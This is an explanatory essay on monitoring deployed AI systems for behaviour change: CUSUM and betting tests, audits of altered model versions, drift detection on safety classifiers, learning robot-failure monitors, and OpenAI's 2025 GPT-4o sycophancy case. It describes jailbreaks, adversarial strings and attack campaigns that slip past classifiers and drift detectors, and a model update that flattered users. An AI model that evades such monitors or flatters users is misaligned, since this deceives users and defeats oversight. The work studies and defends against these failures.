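The standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose a checker flags 1% of a chat assistant's outputs, and the deployer wants to know if that rate rises to 3%. A flagged output is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a running sum. An unflagged output is slightly less likely at 3%, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. In general, the sum S changes with each output x by

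S ← max(0, S + ln(p_new(x)/p_old(x)))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of x with and without the change. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a height h.

At a 1% rate, each output lowers the sum by 0.009 on average, so the sum stays near zero most of the time. At 3%, each output raises it by 0.013 on average. Stopping the sum at zero prevents a long period at 1% from delaying the detection of a later change. Without that floor, 100,000 outputs at 1% would push the sum to about −920, and it would take another 70,000 outputs at 3% to raise an alarm.

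The average rise per output after the change is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old:

D = 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

The delay is therefore about h/D. The height h also limits false alarms. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e^h. If h is ln 10,000 (about 9.21), that average is at least 10,000 outputs.

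| Flagged rate rises from 1% to | D | Average delay in outputs | Flagged outputs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 47 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 | 21 |
| 15% | 0.277 | 33 | 5 |

No detector can do much better than CUSUM. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) both show that when the required average time to a false alarm, γ, is large, the average delay must be at least about ln γ divided by D. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay is, to a first approximation, the shortest possible.

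Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. On a service with a million outputs a day, an average of 10,000 outputs between false alarms would mean 100 false alarms a day. Raising h to ln(10⁹), or 20.7, reduces that to at most about one every 1,000 days and increases the delay in detecting a rise to 3% from 700 outputs to about 1,570.

These delays hold only if the deployer guessed the new rate correctly. A detector set for 3% still catches a rise to 15%, but takes about 62 outputs, compared with 33 for a detector set for 15%. If the detector is set for 15% and the rate rises only to 3%, its sum still falls on average, so it would raise an alarm only after a chance cluster of flagged outputs. It's therefore safer to set the detector for the smallest rise worth catching.

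### Why rare harms take so long

If a harm rises from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 3 in 10,000, the same h gives a delay of about 71,000 outputs, 100 times as long as for a rise from 1% to 3%. About 21 of those outputs would be harmful, the same number as before. For a given relative increase, the delay depends on how many harmful outputs the detector must receive, and a better statistical method can't reduce that number much.

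The calculation also assumes that someone identifies every harmful output. If reviewers check a random 1% of outputs, the detector still needs about 21 labelled cases, but the policy will have produced about 2,100 harmful outputs by then. A deployer who can't accept 21 cases of some harm should investigate each case as it appears rather than wait for a change detector.

### A test that allows constant checking

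CUSUM will raise a false alarm on any stream that runs long enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a new model version differs from the old one may prefer a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't provide that limit. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on fresh data for 100 days, has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

Testing by betting solves the problem. An imaginary account starts with 1 unit and bets on each output. To bet on a rise from 1% to 3%, the account triples when the checker flags an output and otherwise shrinks by a factor of 0.97/0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is

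0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

so the account isn't expected to grow. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of such an account ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the auditor raises an alarm when the account reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. If the rate really was 3% from the start, the account reaches 20 after about 230 outputs.

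A single account works badly if the change comes late, because it may have lost almost all its money by then. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains how CUSUM avoids this by opening a new account at every observation and tracking the one with the most money. Because each new account could win by luck, CUSUM guarantees only that the average time between false alarms is at least 1/α.

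The bets can also change over time, provided the bettor chooses each one before seeing the next observation, so a monitor can learn what has changed while it is still testing. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptive monitor on three data streams, including one from a deployed AI system that writes clinical notes. One kind learns from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text or images, and the other asks a language model to suggest concepts that might have become more common. The adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level, and the concept-based monitors also helped to identify the cause.

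The game is fair only if the bettor knows the average result before the change, which in practice the deployer has to estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds as the set of stored examples grows, and report that 30 examples were enough in their tests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, by Jun Wen Leong, reports simulations of a different betting test. It raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of 500-prompt streams when the true average was known, but in 1.0% to 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 examples. It would be sensible to store far more than 30 examples when they are easy to collect.

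### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used a betting account to check whether a model still behaves like an approved version. The auditor needs access to both versions, but only through their outputs:

1. Send the same prompt to both models.
2. Score both answers for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
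3. Pass the two scores through a small neural network, φ, trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models apart.
4. Multiply the account by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score))/e^ε, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.
5. Retrain φ with the new scores included, then repeat with the next prompt.

The auditor tolerates a true average gap of up to ε between the two φ values. If the gap is within this limit, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. Since both models answer the same prompts, a change in users can't set off the alarm.

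Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models, saving 10 altered versions of each, and tested whether their toxicity differed from the original models'. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. The test needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

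Five versions of Llama 3 were each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity. With ε set to the difference caused by changing only the sampling settings, the test flagged all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of them was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. These results are a good reason to audit behaviour that a fine-tune wasn't meant to affect.

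The test can easily miss a change that affects very few prompts. If an update changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none of the affected prompts. Richter and colleagues make the same point about backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. The test also needs a reliable score for the behaviour, and no such score exists yet for deception.

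An alarm doesn't mean the model got worse either. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya-23, a multilingual model. After only 100 prompts, the test had detected a difference in nearly all of the 32 runs, but Aya-23's translations were much better.

### Combining human and machine labels

A monitor can separate harmful changes from harmless ones by testing whether errors have increased. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a change as harmful if it raises the model's average error since monitoring began above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. New topics or styles therefore don't count as harmful if the error rate stays the same. The method calculates a lower limit for the average since monitoring began and an upper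 limit for the original level, and raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

To limit the number of human labels, Zhang and colleagues used one at each step, along with 15 labels from another model. They estimated the error rate as

c × (machine-judged errors on the 15) + (human-judged error on the one) − c × (machine-judged error on the one)

where c sets how much they rely on the machine. For example, suppose c is 1 and, over 100 steps, the machine marks 30% of the 1,500 answers without human labels as wrong. On the 100 answers with human labels, the machine marks 28% wrong and people mark 18%. The machine is too strict by 10 points, so the estimate is 20%. A poor machine judge makes the estimate noisier but not biased, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy.

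In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With a better machine judge, GPT-4.1, and a value of c that adapted to past agreement, the alarm came at about step 450. These savings are useful, but even the fastest version needed 170 human labels after the error passed the limit, and that was with a generally allowed false-alarm chance of 25%. Allowing a smaller chance of a false alarm would delay detection further.

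Averaging errors from the start also makes late changes hard to detect. Suppose the error rate is 20%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the rate jumps to 40%. If the jump comes after 200 steps, the average passes the 25% limit within 67 steps. If it comes after 10,000 steps, the average takes more than 3,300 steps to pass the limit. A deployer could restart the average every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

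### Watching a safety classifier's scores

Without human labels, a deployer can still watch the monitor's own scores. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers. Two were small models with 86 million parameters, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five sources:

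- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts
- public jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool DeBERTa

The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of old and new scores that fall below any given value. Leong ran every combination of classifier, source and window size 20 times, for 800 runs in total.

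The detector raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. By this standard, 86.8% of runs succeeded. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but it varied a lot between pairs of classifier and source. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while the added strings took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard.

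False alarms are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. The detector raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. At a million prompts a day, that would be roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. The rate also rose when harmless traffic became more varied. DeBERTa's went from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating the detector's threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

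The changes were also unusually easy to detect, because nearly all the traffic changed at once. In a simulation where harmful prompts made up only part of the traffic, their share had to reach 20% before the same detector caught at least 80% of changes. CUSUM reached that detection rate at a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, when Leong tried CUSUM on mixed harmless traffic, it raised false alarms almost every time in one run and almost never in another, so it's unclear how well it would work in a real deployment.

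### An alarm can mean that the classifier works

In most of these tests, harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. A good classifier should score harmful prompts higher, so the alarm shows that the traffic changed, not that the classifier became less accurate. In the test with long texts, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised alarms, mostly in response to the harmless text around the missing passages.

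Real failures can be harder to detect. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with added strings that had made DeBERTa misclassify them as harmless, and ran them through all four classifiers. DeBERTa scored most of them near 0.01, as it did harmless prompts, so its detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard's detector raised an alarm in 14 of 40, because Llama Guard still classified the prompts as harmful and its scores rose. Twenty-two prompts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but any attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones leaves little sign in the scores. A second classifier with different weaknesses can help.

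### Why recalibration worked for some classifiers

After an alarm, Leong tried to make the classifiers' decisions reliable again without new labels. For each prompt, a conformal method gave the set of labels it couldn't rule out, which could contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the set would contain the true label for 90% of prompts. All four classifiers were close to this target before the change. On paraphrased attacks, coverage fell to 39.5% for DeBERTa and below 20% for both large classifiers.

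The repair gives a stored example more weight if it resembles the new prompts. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish stored embeddings from new ones, used its outputs as weights, and kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. The new weights changed the score above which the method ruled out a label.

| Classifier | Paraphrases: before repair | After | Jailbreaks: before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
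| DeBERTa | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

For the last three classifiers, the simple model could separate stored prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore rated all 300 stored examples as completely unlike the new prompts, and each received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights barely change the result, so the repair failed, and the system gave no warning.

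An embedding from Llama Guard has 4,096 numbers, so with a few hundred prompts the simple model can almost always find some combination of those numbers that separates two groups, even if the combination is meaningless. Leong showed this for Text-Moderation by splitting harmless prompts from one source into two random groups. The simple model sorted the examples it had trained on with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on others. Embeddings from Text-Moderation and DeBERTa both have 768 numbers, but DeBERTa's didn't cause this problem in the same test, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

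Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers before computing the weights raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong didn't measure how compression affected coverage on the other kinds of attack.

Even the successful repairs may not have made the classifiers more useful. A method that answers "harmful or harmless" for every prompt has 100% coverage, and Leong didn't measure how often the repaired method did this. DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreaks ended higher than before the change, which suggests that its answers had become less specific. The stored examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the weights had to correct for a change in labels, which they weren't designed to do.

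### Harm in a small part of the traffic

A severe change that affects only one group of users can be almost invisible in the overall flagged rate. If one topic accounts for 2% of outputs and its flagged rate rises from 1% to 15%, the overall rate rises only to 1.28%. With h = ln 10,000, a CUSUM on all outputs would take about 25,000 outputs to detect this change. A CUSUM on that topic alone would need 33 outputs on the topic, or about 1,700 outputs overall.

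The deployer could divide all the traffic into 50 such topics and watch each separately without making false alarms more frequent. Each detector would average at least 10,000 of its own outputs between false alarms, and each output would go to only one detector, so all 50 together would still average about 10,000 outputs between false alarms. However, it is hard to know beforehand which divisions matter.

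In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several monitors at once on a classifier of toxic comments. Separate monitors measured the overall change in the text, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the toxic comments it missed. An alarm from any monitor triggered an update. The researchers trained the classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017.

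| Monitor | Change | Alarm threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Uncertainty | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

This supports watching specific harms, but it doesn't show that the overall monitor couldn't detect the change. Xin and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and 0.30 was very high. Overall text change reached only 0.28 in another test, where they moved the classifier to hate speech that people had written to fool such models. The two monitors that raised alarms in the table also relied on human labels. Without those labels, a deployer would have had only the three that raised no alarm. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement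 between models instead, but didn't test either.

### From an alarm to a repair

Xie lists several responses to an alarm, including recalibration, a fallback system, human review and suspending a feature. The alarm alone doesn't show which to choose, because very different problems can cause the same change in scores.

| Cause of higher scores | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| More users send familiar kinds of attack | Review the attacks and leave the monitor alone |
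| Users send a new kind of harmless prompt | Reset the threshold with examples of it |
| An update raised all the scores | Reset the threshold with stored harmless prompts |
| An update also damaged the ranking | Realign or refit the probe, then reset the threshold |

Scoring stored prompts again can narrow down the cause. If their scores have changed, the policy or the monitor has changed; otherwise, the change probably comes from the users. Someone still has to read some of the new prompts to tell attacks from harmless ones, because the worst error would be to reset the threshold on attacks mistaken for harmless prompts.

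Recalibrating immediately after an alarm can also go wrong because the recent data include prompts from before the change. If an alarm comes 40 prompts after the change, a window of 100 prompts still contains 60 from before it. The last time the CUSUM sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. But in the example of a rise from 1% to 3%, only about 21 flagged outputs would have arrived since then. That may be enough to show a reviewer what has gone wrong, but probably not enough to refit a probe.

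Even when an update improves a classifier, it may be unclear why. When an alarm triggered an update, Xin and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on 800 recent comments, mostly toxic ones it was likely to miss and harmless ones it was likely to flag. On the hate-speech dataset, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. But they also chose a new threshold for the updated classifier, using data from the same dataset and aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments. The original classifier kept a threshold chosen on its old data, so resetting the threshold without fine-tuning might have produced much of the gain. Accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 60.1%, on a test set where flagging every comment would have been about 55% accurate.

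## Robot failure monitors that keep learning in use

A team that relies on a change detector repairs its monitor only after an alarm. If the team soon learns whether each of the monitor's decisions was right, it can instead update the monitor after every decision. Robotics teams come close to this, because every attempt at a task ends and someone can usually see whether it worked.

The robots in this section run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. *SAFE* describes a monitor that reads the model's activations during an attempt and scores the risk of failure, so the robot can stop or ask for help. Developers train the monitor on recorded attempts, each with one label for success or failure, and then freeze it.

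In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) let a similar monitor keep learning. It receives one label after each attempt, but no signal that the lighting, the task or the policy has changed.

### Refitting only the last layer

Before deployment, Jadhav and colleagues train a small network on the policy's activations. Its hidden layers then stay fixed. Each time the policy plans its next few movements, these layers produce a list z of 130 numbers, including a constant and the share of the time limit already used. The risk score is θ · z, where θ is the last layer's weights. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest score so far in the attempt passes a threshold.

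After each attempt, the monitor chooses the θ that minimises

sum over past attempts of ρ^age × average of (outcome − θ · z)² + a‖θ − θ_old‖²

The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, age is the number of attempts since then, and θ_old is the original last layer. Averaging within each attempt prevents long attempts from counting more than short ones. The last term is the anchor, which pulls θ towards the original layer. Leaving out a tiny penalty on large weights, the exact solution is

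θ = (A + aI)⁻¹(b + aθ_old)

where I is the identity matrix, and A and b are running totals of zzᵀ and outcome × z, averaged within each attempt and discounted by age. The monitor therefore doesn't have to store old attempts. An update took about 4 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

Jadhav and colleagues first tried training the whole network with small gradient steps. The hidden weights changed by less than 3%, and the monitor never clearly beat a frozen one.

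### How strong should the anchor be?

The simplest case has a single weight, with z always equal to 1 and no discounting. After n attempts,

θ = (n × average outcome + a × θ_old)/(n + a)

so the anchor counts as much as a extra attempts that all agreed with the old layer. Suppose the correct weight moved by Δ just before these attempts, and each outcome has noise with standard deviation σ. The lag is then aΔ/(n + a) and the noise is σ√n/(n + a). The sum of their squares is smallest at a = σ²/Δ², whatever n is. Noisy outcomes call for a strong anchor and large changes for a weak one. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.16, the best anchor is about 10.

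| Anchor a | Lag after 10 attempts | Noise after 10 | Combined error after 10 | Combined error after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.145 | 0.014 | 0.146 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.151 |

Without an anchor, the error after 10 attempts is about as large as if the monitor had learned nothing, but after 60 attempts a weak anchor hardly matters. The experimental results were much the same. On real robots, with a few dozen outcomes after each change, removing the anchor lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, and strengthening it from 10 to 1,000 lowered AUROC by 0.14. In simulation, with 60 outcomes per condition, removing the anchor made little difference on four of five test suites.

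In this example, the nth attempt has a step size η of 1/(n + a), so the monitor becomes less responsive with age. The discount, ρ = 0.999, stops η from falling much below 0.001. The longest simulated deployment had only 540 attempts, so the results don't show how well an old monitor would respond to a change.

### Why only successes move the threshold

The threshold follows the self-correcting rule of Gibbs and Candès, with η = 0.05 and a target of 10% false alarms, but it changes only after successful attempts. An alarm during a failing attempt is correct, so it shouldn't raise the threshold. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every attempt, the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures and 0.5% of successes. If a third of attempts fail, that is about 10% of all attempts, so the rule had met the 10% target across all attempts instead of across successes. With updates only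 after successes, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failures and 8.2% of successes.

After N successes, the average false-alarm rate over the whole period is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, even while θ is changing. After 1,000 successes, that is within 2.1 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to this average, not to shorter periods. When the lighting and the objects changed together, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In one suite, 77% of attempts failed under those conditions, leaving only about 14 successes in each block of 60 attempts to correct the threshold.

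The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so even a monitor with random scores could satisfy it. The learning monitor flagged 80–97% of failures by the end of the attempt, compared with 39–90% for the frozen one, but this probably overstates the learning monitor's advantage. Failing attempts in simulation run until the time limit, and the learning monitor can raise its score just because an attempt has run for a long time, whereas the frozen monitor gives elapsed time no direct weight. An exploratory analysis counted only alarms raised in less time than the task's fastest successful attempt took. On the main test suite, the learning monitor caught 48% of failures within that time and the frozen one caught 39%.

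### Learning compared with resetting

The simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The conditions changed without notice every 60 attempts, for example with dimmer light, a moved camera or a worn gripper. Jadhav and colleagues designed the method on one suite of tasks, fixed its settings, then tested it once on five others. They calculated AUROC within each task so that a monitor couldn't raise its score just by recognising hard tasks. They also ignored the part of each attempt that came after the time the quickest successful attempt took.

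| Test suite | Frozen | Reset on detected drift | Learning, no anchor | Learning, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Design tasks, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| Design tasks, another fine-tuned policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.650 | 0.656 |

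The version without an anchor started its running totals from the attempts recorded before deployment, which may be why it did so well. Jadhav and colleagues planned the comparisons with the frozen and resetting monitors in advance. The learning monitor scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the frozen one on four suites. The main result was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.026), but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

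Learning didn't help in the last suite, where the difference was −0.008 (interval −0.028 to +0.010). An anchor of 1,000 did as well there as any weaker one, which suggests that this kind of update could hardly improve the original layer.

The resetting monitor retrained its network on recent attempts whenever a drift detector raised an alarm, and it did worse than the frozen monitor on every suite. Late detection explains only part of this, because a reset also discards earlier outcomes that are still useful. When Jadhav and colleagues fully reset the monitor at the true moment of change on two suites, it still scored below the frozen monitor, with 0.691 against 0.705 and 0.684 against 0.719.

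They then replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms running four models. Each monitor started with 15 attempts at one task. The task later changed in all but two cases, usually along with the fine-tuned policy. In those two, only the policy version changed.

| Model | Frozen | Full reset at the true switch | Learning, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
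| π0 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

Here the reset monitor beat the frozen one, probably because a monitor fitted to a few attempts by a different policy had little worth keeping. The learning monitor beat the reset monitor by 0.044 on average. It took time to pull ahead of the frozen monitor. In the first ten attempts after a switch, the learning and frozen monitors both averaged 0.53, but by attempts 21 to 30 the learning monitor averaged 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51.

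The comparison with the frozen monitor was planned in advance for the last three models. The SmolVLA figures and all comparisons with a full reset are exploratory. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the learning monitor did worse than the frozen one, averaging 0.56 against 0.62. The real-robot tests used only five attempts to calibrate each threshold, too few to tell whether false alarms would stay near 10%.

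### Repairing a moderation classifier only after an alarm

A company that moderates a chat assistant doesn't find out whether each decision was right. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) therefore collect new labels only after an alarm. They keep the moderation classifier frozen and add two linear probes that read its activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the deployer's written rules, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance of error is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

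A wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes agreed with the rules more often than a shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. However, the same language model labelled both the training and test data. Agreement with human labels rose in four of the six classifier-dataset combinations and fell in the other two, by 0.3 and 2.9 points.

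The probes also serve as a drift detector, which raises an alarm when they find more doubtful verdicts than usual. The repair then goes as follows:

1. Label 300 recent items and refit the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged.
2. Test the result on 300 other labelled items. Accept it if detection and wrongful blocking are each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift.
3. If it fails, add another 300 labels and try again, up to 1,200.
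4. If it still fails, fine-tune the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic. The refitted probes passed the test in 79 episodes, and the other 21 were left for fine-tuning. Refitting used a median of 600 labels per episode. It improved detection in only 44 of the 79, and the median change was 1.4 points, so the old probes might have passed many of these tests too.

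They fine-tuned for only one episode. In that episode, refitted probes on the original classifier failed the 300-item test but passed a larger, 2,820-item test, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary. The small test contained 47 unsafe items, so a single item changed the detection rate by 2.1 points, which is coarse for a tolerance of 5 points. A deployer could avoid some fine-tuning by using a larger test.

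### When are outcome labels good enough?

A monitor can learn steadily only if failures are frequent. If 30% of a robot's attempts fail, 60 attempts provide 18 examples of failure. Examples of a rare harm in chat replies arrive far more slowly, which also limits change detectors.

The monitor also depends on receiving outcome labels. On the real-robot data, hiding half of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.060, and delaying outcomes by five attempts lowered it by 0.021. An alarm can hide an outcome, because if the robot stops, no one learns whether it would have succeeded. If every alarm stopped the robot, only successes without alarms would update the threshold. Each would lower it by 0.005 and nothing would raise it, so the monitor would eventually flag almost everything. To prevent this, an operator would have to let some flagged attempts continue, where that is safe. Jadhav and colleagues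 found that stopping had a small effect on θ when half of the flagged attempts continued, but they did not test its effect on the threshold.

People labelled the real-robot attempts. Having a vision-language model judge the recordings would save their time, but its labels may be unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, of 0.77. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact. The judges also tended to label attempts as successes when the evidence was unclear. Randomly reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the AUROC of Jadhav and colleagues' monitor by 0.036 on the real-robot data, and consistent errors could do more damage. If the monitor correctly flags a failure that the judge labels a success, the update lowers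 the score of similar attempts and raises the threshold for flagging a failure.

A judge can become less reliable even as the robot improves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. Training raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some failures ended with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor. A fixed judge misclassified 31.1% of these as successes before training and 50.0% after it, because a larger share of them were then below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap beneath the cube. Mistakes of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. The study covers one simple controller in simulation, but it shows that a judge's accuracy on earlier failures may not carry over to those that remain after training.

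With text, a harm can stay hidden indefinitely, since a user who receives dangerous instructions has no reason to report them. Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of attack campaigns, and two ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. After each earlier repair, they had added the attacks to what the detector treated as normal traffic, so the new campaign no longer looked unusual. Without an alarm, there were no new labels to show whether the campaign was doing harm. Continuously labelling a small random sample would probably have revealed these campaigns, which were set to grow to 30% of traffic, but it would rarely find a harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

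## When checks lagged in production: OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 cases

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which failure they were looking for and had labels to measure it, but a company releasing a product may not know what to look for or have such labels. OpenAI has described several cases in which its checks missed something its models had started to do. The accounts are unusually detailed, but most of the evidence comes from the company itself.

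### A reward that favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

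Each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose the old reward puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05 and training to the optimum, a lead of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the frank answer by about 160,000, while the combined changes multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 55. Tests of each change alone would therefore show almost no flattery, and it would become more likely only in the release that combined all three.

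OpenAI also tested the combined model before release.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Flattery can raise approval |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

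The user trial was the weakest of these checks because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward, so extra flattery could appear as an improvement. The expert testers gave the only independent warning, and OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

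This was a failure of coverage, because no release test measured the behaviour that the changed reward encouraged. Faster updating wouldn't have prevented it, since the ratings were fresh and a reward model refitted to them every hour would have learned the same preference for flattery. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an evaluation stays valid only while the released model matches the tested one, but in this case the model had not changed after testing.

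In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply within seconds but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad. A faster refit would have made this timing problem worse. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should make the reward more accurate but also slower to respond to changes in the model.

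In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised more changes to its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat poor behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates.

Outsiders could confirm the behaviour but not its cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that many users shared screenshots of fawning replies. The software developer Simon Willison found the first post-mortem thin but welcomed the detail in the second (Willison, 2025). But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post-mortem includes an experiment that removes the ratings signal and retrains the model, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much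 from the other changes.

### Why checking one action at a time wasn't enough

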